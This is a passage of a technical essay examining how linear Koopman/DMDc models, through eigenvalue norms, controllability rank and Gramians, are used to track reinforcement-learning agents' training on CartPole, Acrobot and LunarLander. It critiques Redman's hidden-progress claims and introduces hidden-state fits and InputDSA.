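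This cannot happen if $A$ is *normal*, that is, if $A^\top A = AA^\top$. *Controlling Transient Amplification Improves Long-horizon Rollouts* (Pervez and Locatello, 2026) explains that a normal matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors and that the largest possible growth over $t$ steps is exactly $\rho(A)^t$. The eigenvectors of a non-normal matrix can be nearly parallel. A small starting state may then be the sum of two large components that almost cancel. Once one has decayed more than the other, they no longer cancel and the state grows.

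*Input-Side Variance Suppression under Non-Normal Transient Amplification in Continuous-Control Reinforcement Learning* (Wu, 2026) isolated the effect in synthetic closed loops that all had a spectral radius of 0.93 and differed only in the geometry of their eigenvectors. Peak growth correlated at 0.996 with the condition number of the eigenvector matrix, which rises as eigenvectors become nearly parallel. The spread of the states under random disturbances also rose with the condition number. In one strongly non-normal loop, a deviation could grow 5.55-fold before it decayed, which an analyst could not have predicted from the spectral radius alone.

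When eigenvalues have a norm of exactly 1, growth can continue indefinitely. *Inertia-Sensitive Kreiss Bounds for J-Selfadjoint Matrices* (2026) describes the general case, in which a repeated eigenvalue on the unit circle has fewer independent eigenvectors than repetitions. CartPole's freely rolling cart is an example. Both of its eigenvalues are 1, and a single push gives it a velocity of about 0.20, so without further pushes it would drift 0.8 units in 200 steps.

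Non-normality also makes the eigenvalues less reliable. If a small fitting error changed the zero in the example matrix to 0.005, the eigenvalues would become $0.9 \pm \sqrt{2 \times 0.005}$, or 1.0 and 0.8. With a normal matrix, an error of size 0.005 would leave every eigenvalue within 0.005 of a true one. *Non-normal spectral signatures of instability in neural network training dynamics* (2026) describes this sensitivity with the *pseudospectrum*, the set of all eigenvalues that errors up to a given size could produce. For an agent, refitting $A$ on random subsets of the episodes would give a rough idea of this sensitivity.

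To detect transient growth, Li and Maulik use the Kreiss constant,

$$\mathcal{K}(A) = \sup_{|\zeta|>1}\,(|\zeta| - 1)\,\|(\zeta I - A)^{-1}\|,$$

which is a lower bound on the peak growth. (Their printed formula divides by the norm instead of multiplying, which would make the constant infinite for every matrix.) For a model with 16 rows, it is simpler to compute the first 200 powers of $A$ and plot their norms.

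If the model uses time delays, such a plot should include only the newest state. Suppose a variable is multiplied by 0.9 at each step and stacked with its previous value. A deviation of $(1, 0)$ then becomes $(0.9, 1)$ after one step. The norm of the stacked vector grows by 35 per cent, even though the variable shrinks, because the model copies the old value into the second entry.

### A fall can mean different things

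When the maximum eigenvalue norm falls from 1.05 to 1.00, deviations in the model stop growing. If it then falls to 0.90, any deviation shrinks by half within seven steps. Both changes appear as a falling line on a plot of the norm against training time.

| Maximum eigenvalue norm | Size of a deviation of 1 after 50 steps | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|
| 1.05 | 11.5 | doubles in 14 steps |
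| 1.01 | 1.6 | doubles in 70 steps |
| 1.00 | 1 | neither |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | halves in 69 steps |
| 0.90 | 0.005 | halves in 7 steps |

(The table assumes that the deviation lies along the eigenvector of the largest eigenvalue.)

"Closer to 1" is therefore ambiguous unless the side is given. Averaging over agents can also hide the side. If half of them have a norm of 0.95 and half 1.05, the mean is 1.00, which describes none of them. Norms from different simulators are hard to compare because they depend on the length of a time step. Motion that shrinks to 0.98 of its size each step would shrink to 0.82 in a simulator with steps ten times as long.

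The desirable value depends on the task. For their own measure, Li and Maulik regard a spectral radius above 1 as a warning sign when the agent has to hover, but as normal during parts of a walking cycle. They altered LunarLander so that the craft had to hover and plotted four runs. In the one that crashed, the craft entered a region of high spectral radius before crashing.

Redman also interprets the norm differently by task. He takes a lower norm as a sign of more stable behaviour on CartPole and LunarLander, but of less stable, more transient behaviour on Acrobot, where the agent needs such behaviour to throw the arm upwards. Each interpretation is plausible, but an analyst who chooses one after seeing which agents earn more reward can make almost any trend fit. The LunarLander schematic partly avoids this problem because it gives a value just below 1 for a controlled landing. A stricter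 test would fix the expected value for each task before training.

### Counting the directions that inputs can reach

The controllability matrix comes from running the model forward from zero. One input takes it to $z_1 = Bu_0$, a second to $z_2 = ABu_0 + Bu_1$, and after $n$ steps the state is a combination of the columns of

$$\mathcal{C} = [B\;\; AB\;\; A^2B\; \cdots\; A^{n-1}B],$$

where $n$ is the length of $z$. The rank of $\mathcal{C}$ is the number of independent directions among these columns. Longer input sequences add none, because $A^n$ is always a combination of lower powers of $A$. If the rank is $n$, suitable inputs can take the model to any state, and the model is *controllable*. Redman normalises the rank so that 1 means full rank, which amounts to dividing it by $n$.

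That denominator is the length of the lifted state, which the analyst chooses. Adding an input $u$ to the second variable of the earlier example gives $x_1 \mapsto 0.9\,x_1$ and $x_2 \mapsto 0.5\,x_2 + 0.31\,x_1^2 + u$. The input reaches only $x_2$, so the normalised rank is one half. In the exact lifted model with coordinates $(x_1, x_2, x_1^2)$, the input still reaches only $x_2$, and the normalised rank falls to one third only because there is an extra coordinate. In a similar system, Brunton and colleagues find that the lifted and nonlinear criteria agree on which direction the input cannot reach.

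Computing the rank also requires a tolerance, because rounding errors turn exact zeros into tiny numbers. NumPy, the standard Python library for matrices, counts the singular values above a tolerance, which by default is the largest singular value times the longer side of the matrix times $2.2 \times 10^{-16}$. CartPole's controllability matrix has 16 rows and 32 columns, so a direction a hundred trillion times weaker than the strongest would still count toward the rank. NumPy's documentation says this default accounts only for rounding errors, and suggests a tolerance near the uncertainty of the data if that uncertainty is larger than the default. For matrices fitted to an agent's recordings, it is larger by many orders of magnitude. Redman does not state which tolerance the ranks use.

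MathWorks' *ctrb*, the manual page for a function that builds the controllability matrix, warns that its rank is very sensitive to errors and gives the example

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} 1 & \delta \\ 0 & 1 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ \delta \end{bmatrix}.$$

The columns of $\mathcal{C}$ are $(1, \delta)$ and $(1 + \delta^2, \delta)$, which are independent for any nonzero $\delta$. But by a hand calculation, NumPy with its default settings would give a rank of 1 once $\delta$ falls below about 0.00001. Octave, a free alternative to MATLAB, has a function called *isctrb* that tests controllability with a different algorithm, and Octave's manual recommends it over the rank for numerical reasons.

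### Why delays fill the rank

Suppose a single variable follows $x_{t+1} = ax_t + bu_t$, and the lifted state stacks it with its previous value, $z_t = (x_t, x_{t-1})$. Then

$$A = \begin{bmatrix} a & 0 \\ 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B = \begin{bmatrix} b \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad \mathcal{C} = [B\;\; AB] = \begin{bmatrix} b & ab \\ 0 & b \end{bmatrix}.$$

The determinant of $\mathcal{C}$ is $b^2$, so the rank is 2 and the normalised rank is 1 for any nonzero $b$, even one millionth. NumPy's default tolerance does not change this, because it is relative to the largest singular value, and shrinking $b$ shrinks both singular values by the same factor. The model's eigenvalues are $a$ and 0. The zero eigenvalue belongs to the old copy, which the model discards after one step, so stacking leaves the maximum eigenvalue norm at $|a|$.

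Full rank here means that two successive inputs can set two successive values of $x$, although there is only one physical variable to control. A high normalised rank in a delay model may therefore reflect the stacking, and it does not indicate how strongly or skilfully an agent acts.

For CartPole, stacking leads to a surprisingly wide range of answers. In an exactly linear environment, a stack of four states varies in only seven of its 16 directions, which gives a normalised rank of 0.44. If the fit gives the constant offset from one-hot coding even a tiny value that is not a multiple of the push's own effect, each step has two independent inputs instead of one. The three pushes since the oldest state then add six directions to its four, and the rank rises to 10, or 0.63 of the maximum. Small coefficients on the older states, which a fit may pick up from nonlinear effects, can raise it as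 far as 16. Three models with nearly identical predictions could thus have normalised ranks of 0.44, 0.63 and 1, and the tolerance would decide between them. (This is a derivation from the linearised equations, without truncation; Redman does not report the singular values that would settle which case applies.)

Lifting with functions of the current state has the opposite effect. In $(x_1, x_2, x_1^2)$, the third entry is always the square of the first, so no input can set the two independently. *Differential Geometric Conditions for Koopman Linearizability of Control-Affine Systems* (2026) points out that such lifted states stay on a surface with as many dimensions as the original state. *Learning Control-Relevant Koopman Representations from Input-Output Trajectories* (2026) derives from this that an exact model with a constant $B$ can never be fully controllable if it has more functions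 than the system has state variables. Full rank would then be evidence of an inexact fit. This limit does not apply to delay stacks, because they depend on past inputs as well as the current state.

### Degrees of controllability

The rank of $\mathcal{C}$ shows which directions the inputs can reach, but not how large the inputs must be. Suppose two uncoupled variables are multiplied by 0.98 and 0.97 at each step, and one input adds equally to both. The columns of $\mathcal{C}$ are $(1, 1)$ and $(0.98, 0.97)$, so the rank is 2 and the model is controllable. Starting from zero, an input of 1 takes both variables to 1 in a single step, but taking the first to 1 and the second to −1 in two steps requires an input of 200 followed by one of −195.

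The *controllability Gramian* captures this difference. Over $T$ steps it is

$$W_T = \sum_{i=0}^{T-1} A^i B B^\top (A^\top)^i .$$

The eigenvectors of $W$ are directions in the lifted state, and each eigenvalue measures how far inputs of a given total energy (the sum of their squares) can push the model in that direction. *Centrality measures and the role of non-normality for network control energy reduction* (2018) gives the energy needed to reach a distance of 1 in the worst direction as $1/\lambda_{\min}(W)$. In the example with two variables, the eigenvalues of $W_2$ are about 3.9 and 0.000026, so the worst direction requires an energy of about 39,000. In the delay example, every eigenvalue of $W$ is proportional to $b^2$, so reducing $b$ from 1 to one millionth raises the required energy by a factor of a trillion, while the rank stays at 2.

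*The paradox of controlling complex networks* (2015) found that many networks that pass the rank test have a Gramian too close to singular for any practical calculation. It proposes calling a network controllable in practice only if the ratio of the Gramian's largest eigenvalue to its smallest stays below a limit set by the measurement error and the required precision. That ratio is about 150,000 in the two-variable example.

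Some single-number summaries of the Gramian hide the directions that are hard to control. *On Submodularity and Controllability in Complex Dynamical Networks* (2014) lists several summary numbers, including the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues. In the example the trace is 3.9, which doesn't reveal the hard direction. The Frobenius norm, which Huang and colleagues use, is also dominated by the easy directions. A direction with a small eigenvalue takes a lot of energy to reach, so their paper is wrong to describe such directions as easier to control.

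The Gramian also depends on the first measure. For one variable with $|a| < 1$, its value over an infinite horizon is $b^2/(1 - a^2)$, which is $5.3\,b^2$ for $a = 0.90$ and $25\,b^2$ for $a = 0.98$. Each input has the same immediate effect in both cases, but the effects accumulate more when they decay more slowly. If the maximum eigenvalue norm is 1 or more, the infinite sum usually diverges, so analysts should compare checkpoints over the same finite horizon, such as 20 steps.

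### Free inputs and a fixed policy

Controllability assumes that each input can be any real vector. A CartPole agent has only two choices per step, $(1, 0)$ and $(0, 1)$, so it cannot push with 200 times the normal force. Similarly, a LunarLander agent cannot give the main engine a negative input. Over ten steps, a CartPole agent has at most 1,024 sequences of pushes, so from one starting state it can reach at most 1,024 states at the tenth step, whatever the rank of the controllability matrix.

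The agent's policy also fixes which of these options it takes in each state, or at least the probability of each. The controllability matrix has no term for the policy, so in a linear environment the matrices for a skilled agent and a random one would have the same rank, provided the data separated $A$ from $B$. The rank describes what inputs could do in the model, which may include reaching states that the agent never tries to reach.

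Behaviour can still affect the rank indirectly. Suppose an early LunarLander agent never fires its left engine. The corresponding row of the data matrix contains only zeros, and the pseudoinverse sets the matching column of $B$ to zero. Once the agent starts using the engine, that column becomes nonzero and the rank can rise. This would be a real change in behaviour, but counting how often the agent takes each action would show it more directly. A change in the visited states, the number of retained directions or the size of the fitted offset could also raise the rank.

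### Other quantities and changes of coordinates

The two measures leave out much of what the matrices contain. For example, the phases of complex eigenvalues give the periods of oscillations. Li and Maulik identify oscillating behaviour from the imaginary parts of eigenvalues. This misses negative real eigenvalues, which cause alternation from one step to the next. An agent switching between left and right could easily produce this pattern.

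Eigenvectors, or *modes*, show which variables take part in a motion. They would help to interpret the maximum eigenvalue norm, because the largest eigenvalue may correspond to a motion of little interest, such as the slow drift of the cart. In that case, the norm can stay at 1.00 while the part of the model that describes the pole changes considerably.

The singular values of $B$ measure how strongly the inputs push the state in different directions in one step. Huang and colleagues also consider $V^{-1}B$, where the columns of $V$ are the eigenvectors of $A$. Each row gives each input's effect on one mode, and a row of zeros means no input can excite that mode.

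Some of these quantities depend on the coordinates. Suppose we change coordinates to $\bar z = Tz$ for an invertible matrix $T$, for example by measuring angles in degrees instead of radians. Then $A$ becomes $TAT^{-1}$, $B$ becomes $TB$, the controllability matrix becomes $T\mathcal{C}$, and the Gramian becomes $TWT^\top$.

| Quantity | Any invertible $T$ | Rotations and reflections |
|---|---|---|
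| Eigenvalues of $A$, including phases | same | same |
| Exact rank of $\mathcal{C}$ | same | same |
| Ratio of two inputs' effects on one mode | same | same |
| Singular values of $B$ | change | same |
| Eigenvalues of the Gramian | change | same |
| Peak transient growth | changes | same |

Huang and colleagues state that only rotations and reflections preserve controllability. Their proof is about the eigenvalues of the Gramian, so it does not contradict the table's entry for the rank. They also treat the rows of $V^{-1}B$ as unchanged by any invertible $T$. This is true if $T$ transforms the eigenvectors along with the state, but software usually rescales each eigenvector to length 1, which multiplies the corresponding row by a constant and leaves the ratios within it unchanged.

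Transient growth can depend heavily on units. In the $2 \times 2$ example, measuring the first variable in units ten times as large changes the entry of 2 to 0.2 and reduces the peak growth from 7.8 to 1.01, while the eigenvalues stay at 0.9. The analyst therefore has to decide how many units of cart position count as much as one radian of tilt before checking an agent's model for transient growth. For CartPole, a natural scale would be the limits at which an episode fails, which are 2.4 units for the cart and 12 degrees for the pole.

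## What the fits showed on CartPole, Acrobot and LunarLander

Redman trained agents on all three tasks with both PPO and A2C, using Stable-Baselines3, a Python library of standard training algorithms. Each combination of task and algorithm had 25 agents, each trained from its own random starting network. Redman fitted one model to the 100 new trials at each of five checkpoints per agent. This gave 750 fits in the main runs, all with a mean squared reconstruction error below 0.01.

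| | CartPole | Acrobot | LunarLander |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training length (epochs) | 1,000; later 2,000 for A2C | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Epochs between checkpoints | 200 | 2,000 | 10,000 |
| Longest recorded trial (steps) | 200 | 500 | 1,000 |
| Time delays | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| SVD rank setting | 0.95 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Available actions | 2 | 3 | 4 |

On CartPole, the limit of 200 steps per trial also caps the reward at 200. On Acrobot, an agent loses a point for every step on which the free end of the arm is below the target height, and an agent whose arm never reaches that height scores −500. On LunarLander, an agent gains 100 points for landing and loses 100 for crashing. It also scores more for slower descents and loses points for firing its engines.

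### Reward, eigenvalue norm and controllability rank

| Task | Reward | Maximum eigenvalue norm | Normalised controllability rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | PPO pulls ahead after epoch 200; A2C nearly flat to epoch 1,000 | closer to 1 for PPO; falls late in training for A2C | rises similarly for both |
| Acrobot | A2C ahead early, PPO ahead at the end | falls quickly for A2C, further for PPO | rises more for PPO |
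| LunarLander | higher for PPO | lower for PPO | higher for PPO |

On CartPole, PPO and A2C had similar rewards, norms and ranks at epoch 200. PPO's reward then rose well above A2C's. Redman describes the PPO agents' trajectories as more stable, and notes that A2C's norm at first moved quickly towards less stability.

On Acrobot, A2C reached a reward of about −300 within 2,000 epochs, meaning the arm needed about 300 steps to reach the target height. A2C's eigenvalue norm fell rapidly over the same period. PPO started more slowly, improved steadily after epoch 2,000 and ended with a higher reward. At epoch 6,000 the rewards were similar, but the controllability ranks were very different.

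On LunarLander, PPO earned more reward than A2C after the first checkpoint, with a lower norm and a higher rank. A2C's norm and rank improved at first and then stopped improving. The paper dates the initial improvement to the "first 1000 epochs", but the first checkpoint came at epoch 10,000, so that number is probably a mistake.

The text gives the direction in which the norms change but not their values. On CartPole, it treats both "closer to 1" and "decreasing" as signs of stability, which is consistent only if the norms are above 1. The Acrobot interpretation, that a lower norm means more transient behaviour, fits norms below 1. The LunarLander interpretation, that a lower norm means more stability, fits norms above or below 1.

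Redman concludes that PPO develops greater controllability than A2C on all three tasks, and sees this as support for PPO's reputation as a robust algorithm. The CartPole results do not fit this conclusion, since the paper describes the two algorithms' ranks there as similar.

The plots show the average over 25 agents, with a band of one standard error on each side. This band is much narrower than the spread of individual agents, so a clear gap between two curves is weak evidence about any single agent. If two groups of 25 have equal, normally distributed spreads, their bands stop overlapping once the averages differ by 0.4 standard deviations. At that difference, a randomly chosen agent from the group with the lower average would still have a higher value than one from the other group 39 per cent of the time.

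### How much training the agents had

Redman measures training in epochs without defining the term, and the comparison between PPO and A2C depends on what it means. Stable-Baselines3 counts environment steps. Its training loop collects a full batch of steps, updates the policy, and only then checks whether it has reached the requested total (*Source code for stable_baselines3.common.on_policy_algorithm*). The default batch is 2,048 steps for PPO (*Source code for stable_baselines3.ppo.ppo*) and 5 for A2C (Stable-Baselines3 documentation).

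If an epoch is one environment step, and Redman used the default settings, one copy of the environment, and a separate request for each stretch of training between checkpoints, then each 200-step request on CartPole would give A2C exactly 200 steps and PPO 2,048. By epoch 1,000, A2C would have had 1,000 steps and PPO 10,240. On Acrobot and LunarLander, PPO would get only about 2 per cent more steps than A2C, because 2,000 and 10,000 are just below multiples of 2,048. PPO's lead on CartPole could then come largely from having about ten times as much experience.

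If an epoch is instead one round of data collection and updating, the imbalance is even greater, at 2,048 steps to 5 on every task. But PPO would then have had about 410,000 steps by the first CartPole checkpoint, where its reward was still similar to A2C's. That would be surprisingly slow. SLM Lab's *Discrete Benchmark*, which publishes reference results for standard tasks, allows 200,000 steps for an entire CartPole run. An epoch of one step therefore fits the results better. (This is an inference from the library's defaults; the code that accompanies the paper should settle it.)

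On this reading, most of the agents were still early in training, so the fits would describe early learning more than the behaviour of fully trained agents. SLM Lab trains agents for 300,000 steps on Acrobot and LunarLander, compared with 10,000 and 50,000 here. Its target rewards are above 400 on CartPole, −100 on Acrobot and 200 on LunarLander. A2C's reward of −300 on Acrobot is far below the target, and no agent could reach 400 on CartPole because trials lasted only 200 steps.

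Older results from SLM Lab support PPO's advantage on LunarLander. In an earlier version of the environment, PPO averaged 214, while two versions of A2C averaged 25 and 68.

### The idea of hidden progress

The paper's most ambitious claim is that its two measures can reveal hidden progress. The idea comes from research on networks that seem to learn nothing for a long time and then improve suddenly.

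*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the simplest way a smooth improvement can look sudden. If a test returns 1 when a score is above a threshold and 0 otherwise, its result jumps at the threshold. CartPole's reward has no such threshold, but it can still make progress look small. An uncorrected tilt along the pole's unstable direction grows by about 8 per cent a step. By a hand calculation, it takes about 31 steps to grow from 0.02 radians to the 12-degree limit, and about 40 from 0.01 radians. An agent that halves the tilt it leaves uncorrected therefore gains only nine points of reward.

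*Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (Barak, Edelman and colleagues, 2022) studied networks trained to learn a parity function. Each input is a list of +1s and −1s, and the correct answer is the product of a few entries, so the network has to learn which entries matter. A guess based on all but one of those entries is no better than chance, so the error stays near 50 per cent for a long time and then drops quickly.

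Barak and colleagues found quantities that changed gradually while the error was flat, such as the largest distance that any weight had moved from its starting value. They define a progress measure as a number computed from the state of training that is "predictive of the time to successful convergence". They also found evidence against the idea that training searches at random until it happens to find the answer. Some runs should then succeed almost immediately, but none did in a million trials.

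Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) define a hidden progress measure more strictly in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. It must change before the sudden improvement, vary more smoothly, and have a causal link to it. They trained a small transformer, the type of network behind language models, to add two numbers modulo 113. It memorised its training examples early but answered new ones correctly only after about 10,000 passes through the data, a delay called *grokking*.

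Researchers examined the trained network and found that it treats numbers as rotations and relies on five frequencies. They then removed these frequencies from the output of earlier checkpoints. Between passes 1,400 and 9,400, the removal hurt performance on the training examples more and more, although the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. The network was therefore already building the general solution during that time. In the finished network, removing any of the five frequencies made the loss much worse, while removing all frequencies other than these five improved it, which is direct evidence that the five frequencies cause the good performance.

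*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that researchers usually derive progress measures from the finished mechanism this way and only then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues also acknowledge that their measures cannot predict when the improvement will come.

The eigenvalue norm and the controllability rank have a practical advantage because an analyst can compute them during training, without knowing what the finished agent will do. But Redman does not identify a mechanism by which a change in either measure would raise the reward, and no experiment changes either one to test whether the reward changes too. The causal link that Nanda and colleagues require is missing, so the claim depends on whether the measures predict later reward.

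### The evidence from CartPole

A2C's reward on CartPole was nearly flat for the first 1,000 epochs, but towards the end of that period the eigenvalue norm was falling and the controllability rank was rising. Redman took this as a sign that the agents were improving and trained them for another 1,000 epochs. The reward began to rise after epoch 1,000 and was much higher by epoch 1,600.

The claim is stronger because the measures changed first and because the extra training could have contradicted it. But the test was not hard to pass. If an epoch is one step, the agents had used only 0.5% of SLM Lab's training budget for CartPole by epoch 1,000, so anyone would have expected more training to raise their reward.

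Other results in the paper are mixed. On CartPole, both measures were similar for PPO and A2C at epoch 200, just before PPO's reward rose above A2C's. This is evidence against the claim, because the measures did not predict the difference in reward. The controllability rank also rose about equally for both algorithms by epoch 1,000, although only PPO's reward had improved much.

Acrobot may offer a second case of a measure changing before the reward. At epoch 6,000, PPO and A2C had similar rewards but different ranks, and PPO later finished with the higher reward. PPO's rank was probably already higher than A2C's at epoch 6,000, because it rose more over the whole of training. Redman, however, presents the result only as an example of agents that earn the same reward but behave differently.

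A measure can also change without any later gain in reward. Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026), in *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, trained agents to find a piece of cheese in an 11 by 11 grid. They tracked the local learning coefficient, which measures the complexity of the solution that a network's weights represent. The coefficient rose rapidly whenever the agents' performance suddenly improved. Once the agents had learned to go straight to the cheese, it declined gradually in every run, although the policy and the reward hardly changed. The coefficient depends on the weights, which can change without affecting behaviour. Such changes don't affect the eigenvalue norm or the rank, because both depend on recorded behaviour, but these measures can still change for reasons unrelated to skill.

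The reward curve may hide some of the progress. The caption for the first 1,000 epochs calls it a median, but also says that the plotted line is the mean over 25 agents. This probably means that each agent's score is the median of its 100 trials, and the line is the average of those scores. Suppose all of an agent's trials last 20 steps at one checkpoint, and at the next, 40 of them last 100 steps while the other 60 still last 20. The median is still 20, but the mean has risen to 52. Because DMDc gives every time step equal weight, the 40 longer trials now supply 77 per cent of its data. The eigenvalue norm could therefore change a lot while the median stayed the same. In that case, plotting the mean reward would have shown the progress without any Koopman model.

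### Trial length and model error

Trial length is also a more general problem, because a better CartPole agent keeps the pole up for longer and nearer to upright. This can change the fitted eigenvalues, since the data cover different states and the rank chosen for the fit may differ.

On Acrobot, the reward is essentially minus the length of the trial, so a measure that responded only to trial length would appear to track reward on both CartPole and Acrobot. The norm falls as trials get longer on CartPole and as they get shorter on Acrobot, so length would have to affect it in opposite directions on the two tasks. This could happen because the tasks are so different.

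Reward is less closely tied to trial length in LunarLander than in CartPole or Acrobot. A crash can end a trial early, hovering can use up all 1,000 steps, and a good landing may take any time in between. PPO's combination of higher reward, lower norm and higher rank on LunarLander is therefore harder to attribute to trial length alone, though this is only one comparison between two algorithms.

On CartPole, an analyst could reduce the problem by using only the first ten steps of every trial. Gymnasium starts all trials in the same small range of states, and the equations of motion imply that few would end before the tenth step. With four copies of the state, each full ten-step segment would supply seven transitions, or about 700 per fit, regardless of the agent's skill. If A2C's norm still fell between epochs 600 and 1,000, longer trials could not explain the drop.

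The limit of 0.01 on the reconstruction error does not resolve these doubts, since even a no-change prediction can satisfy it on CartPole. The limit is also the same for all three tasks, though their state variables have different scales. Computing MASE, which scores a model against the no-change prediction, at every checkpoint would show whether the fit's quality changed along with the eigenvalues. If the fit became much better or worse just as A2C's norm fell, the fall might reflect a change in the model's accuracy rather than in the agent's behaviour.

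### Predicting the reward of individual agents

The average norm fell before the average reward rose, but this does not show that the agents whose norms fell most later improved most. Many quantities change steadily during training, and any of them could appear to predict a reward that eventually rises. Comparing different agents at the same epoch would remove this shared trend.

For example, an analyst could try to predict the reward of each of the 25 A2C agents on CartPole at epoch 1,600 from its data at epoch 1,000. The first prediction would use only simple quantities, such as the mean trial length, its change since epoch 800, and the entropy of the policy. The second prediction would add the eigenvalue norm and the controllability rank. If it were more accurate for agents left out of the fit, the two added measures would contain information that the simple quantities lack.

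These baselines take almost no extra computation. Stable-Baselines3 logs the mean reward and length of the last 100 episodes by default, and its PPO code also logs the average entropy with the sign reversed. With two actions, entropy is about 0.69 when both are equally likely and 0.33 when one has a probability of 0.9. Entropy is an especially important baseline because, under some fitting choices, more predictable actions can lower the fitted eigenvalue by themselves. If the norm falls for that reason, tracking entropy would provide the same warning with less computation.

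Twenty-five agents are rather few for this test. A correlation would have to exceed about 0.40 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, and the test would detect a true correlation of 0.5 only about three times in four. More agents would be easy to train, since, according to SLM Lab, runs on CartPole and Acrobot take minutes on an ordinary processor.

The test should also include agents that never improve, for instance because their learning rate is far too low. A useful progress measure should stay nearly constant for these agents. The closest existing case is A2C on LunarLander, where the norm and rank stopped improving and the reward stayed below PPO's. This fits the claim, but again only on average.

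Redman suggests that the measures could help someone decide how long to train a model. That decision usually concerns a single run, so the measures would need to work on individual agents, not only on average over 25 runs.

### Redman's stated limits and proposed extensions

Redman acknowledges that all three environments have discrete actions, deterministic and unchanging dynamics, and a fully observed state, which makes them much simpler than many reinforcement-learning environments. The restriction to discrete actions is probably the easiest to remove, because DMDc was designed for numerical inputs and continuous actions would not need one-hot coding. Partially observed environments would be harder to handle, and for these Redman points to InputDSA, a method from Huang and colleagues.

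Redman also notes that the study covers only two training algorithms and few checkpoints. More frequent checkpoints could show when the norm and rank change. They would also help test the hidden-progress claim, because A2C's nearly flat period on CartPole contains only five measurements per agent.

On all three tasks, A2C's eigenvalue norm changed faster than PPO's. Redman connects this to A2C's early lead on Acrobot and its slow start on CartPole. If the two algorithms trained for different numbers of environment steps on CartPole, the comparison on that task would need to be repeated with equal numbers. Comparing more algorithms could reveal the characteristic biases of each.

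Redman proposes using richer functions of the state, examining further properties of $A$ and $B$, and combining these models of behaviour with models of the agent's internal activity. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published replication of the experiments, no reply to the paper, and no journal or conference version.

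## Fitting the agent's internal state instead of its behaviour

Redman's fits describe how the cart or the lander moves, but not what happens inside the policy network. For a feedforward policy there is little else to fit, because its activations depend only on the current observation. A recurrent network passes its activations, called the hidden state, from one step to the next, so they can carry a memory of earlier observations. DMDc works on recordings of these activations just as it does on recordings of a cart and pole.

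### The observation becomes the input

Let $h_t$ be the hidden activations and $o_t$ the observation that arrives next. A simple recurrent network and its linear model are

$$h_{t+1} = \tanh(Wh_t + Vo_t), \qquad h_{t+1} \approx Ah_t + Bo_t,$$

where $W$ and $V$ are the network's weights. Further layers turn the activations into an action.

| | Behavioural fit | Hidden-state fit |
|---|---|---|
| State | the environment's variables | the network's activations |
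| Input | the agent's action | the observation |
| $A$ describes | how the environment carries its state forward | how the network retains its activations |
| $B$ describes | what an action does to the environment | what an observation does to the activations |

Training changes $W$ and $V$ but never the environment map. A change in $A$ or $B$ can therefore come directly from learning, whereas it cannot in a behavioural fit that properly separates the two matrices.

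A linear model with the network's activations as its state and the observations as its input can help answer questions about memory. Suppose a simulated fly loses the scent it is following and turns across the wind. The recorded path shows the turn, but not whether it came from a memory of the last puff of odour or a reaction to the present wind. In the fitted model, an eigenvalue of 0.98 means that the trace of an observation takes 34 steps to fade by half, while with an eigenvalue of 0.5 it is almost gone after six. The columns of $B$ show which observations move the activations, and how strongly. Two agents that earn the same reward could differ in how long these traces last or in how observations affect their activations.

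The fit is still a linear approximation of a nonlinear system. The slope of tanh is 1 at zero and 0.42 at 1, so a single unit with a recurrent weight of 0.95 has a local eigenvalue of 0.95 when its total input is near zero and 0.40 when it is near 1. Stronger observations can therefore make an agent's memory seem shorter even when its weights are the same.

Feedback also remains, because the activations determine the action, the action changes the environment, and the environment supplies the next observation. If that observation is close to a linear function of the activations, the data again do not determine $A$ and $B$ separately. Randomness in the environment, such as turbulence, reduces this problem.

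With an artificial network, the analyst can also cut the loop. The weights are known, so the network can run without its environment on any sequence of observations. Random sequences would make the input independent of the state but might drive the network into states it never visits during the task. Observations recorded from other agents would be more realistic, and this network's actions would have had no influence on them. The analyst could also differentiate the network's equation at each recorded state and compare the exact local matrices with the fitted ones. (These checks are inferences from how such networks work, not steps in the studies below.)

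### Aligning two networks

Comparing the matrices of two networks entry by entry is meaningless because the numbering of the units is arbitrary. If unit 1 in one network has the same function as unit 2 in another, their matrices differ even when the networks are otherwise identical. InputDSA, the method of Huang and colleagues, rotates or reflects one model to match the other as closely as possible, then measures the remaining difference.

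It extends dynamical similarity analysis (DSA), a 2023 method from some of the same researchers, which compares only the state matrices:

$$d_{\text{DSA}} = \min_{Q}\,\|QA_1Q^\top - A_2\|_F .$$

Here $Q$ ranges over all orthogonal matrices (rotations and reflections), and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. DSA has no input term, so two identical networks can look different just because they received different observations.

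InputDSA aligns the controllability matrices $\mathcal{C} = [B\;\;AB\;\;A^2B\,\cdots]$ instead:

$$d_{\text{InputDSA}} = \min_{Q}\,\|Q\,\mathcal{C}_1 - \mathcal{C}_2\|_F^2 .$$

Each block of $\mathcal{C}$ traces an input one step further through the network, so the comparison covers both how observations enter and how the network passes them on. DSA needs an iterative search that takes about a second, whereas InputDSA finds the best $Q$ in about a millisecond with a single SVD. If $\mathcal{C}_2\mathcal{C}_1^\top = USV^\top$, then $Q = UV^\top$. With $Q$ fixed, $\|QA_1Q^\top - A_2\|_F^2$ gives a separate score for the intrinsic dynamics (those of $A$), and $\|QB_1 - B_2\|_F^2$ gives one for the input-driven part.

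Huang and colleagues state that the distance is zero only if a rotation or reflection turns one model into the other. Their proof needs a further condition, that inputs reach every direction of the state. Take two networks with

$$A_1 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad A_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0.9 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.2 \end{bmatrix}, \qquad B_1 = B_2 = \begin{bmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{bmatrix}.$$

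No input reaches the second unit, so the controllability matrices are equal and the distance is zero, even though that unit's activity decays at different rates in the two systems. DSA gives a distance of 0.3 for the same pair. A similar but milder problem arises when inputs reach some directions only weakly, because the alignment then depends mostly on the directions they reach easily. Huang and colleagues found this bias in models with about 30 dimensions and reduced it by adding blocks with powers of $A^\top$.

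### SubspaceDMDc

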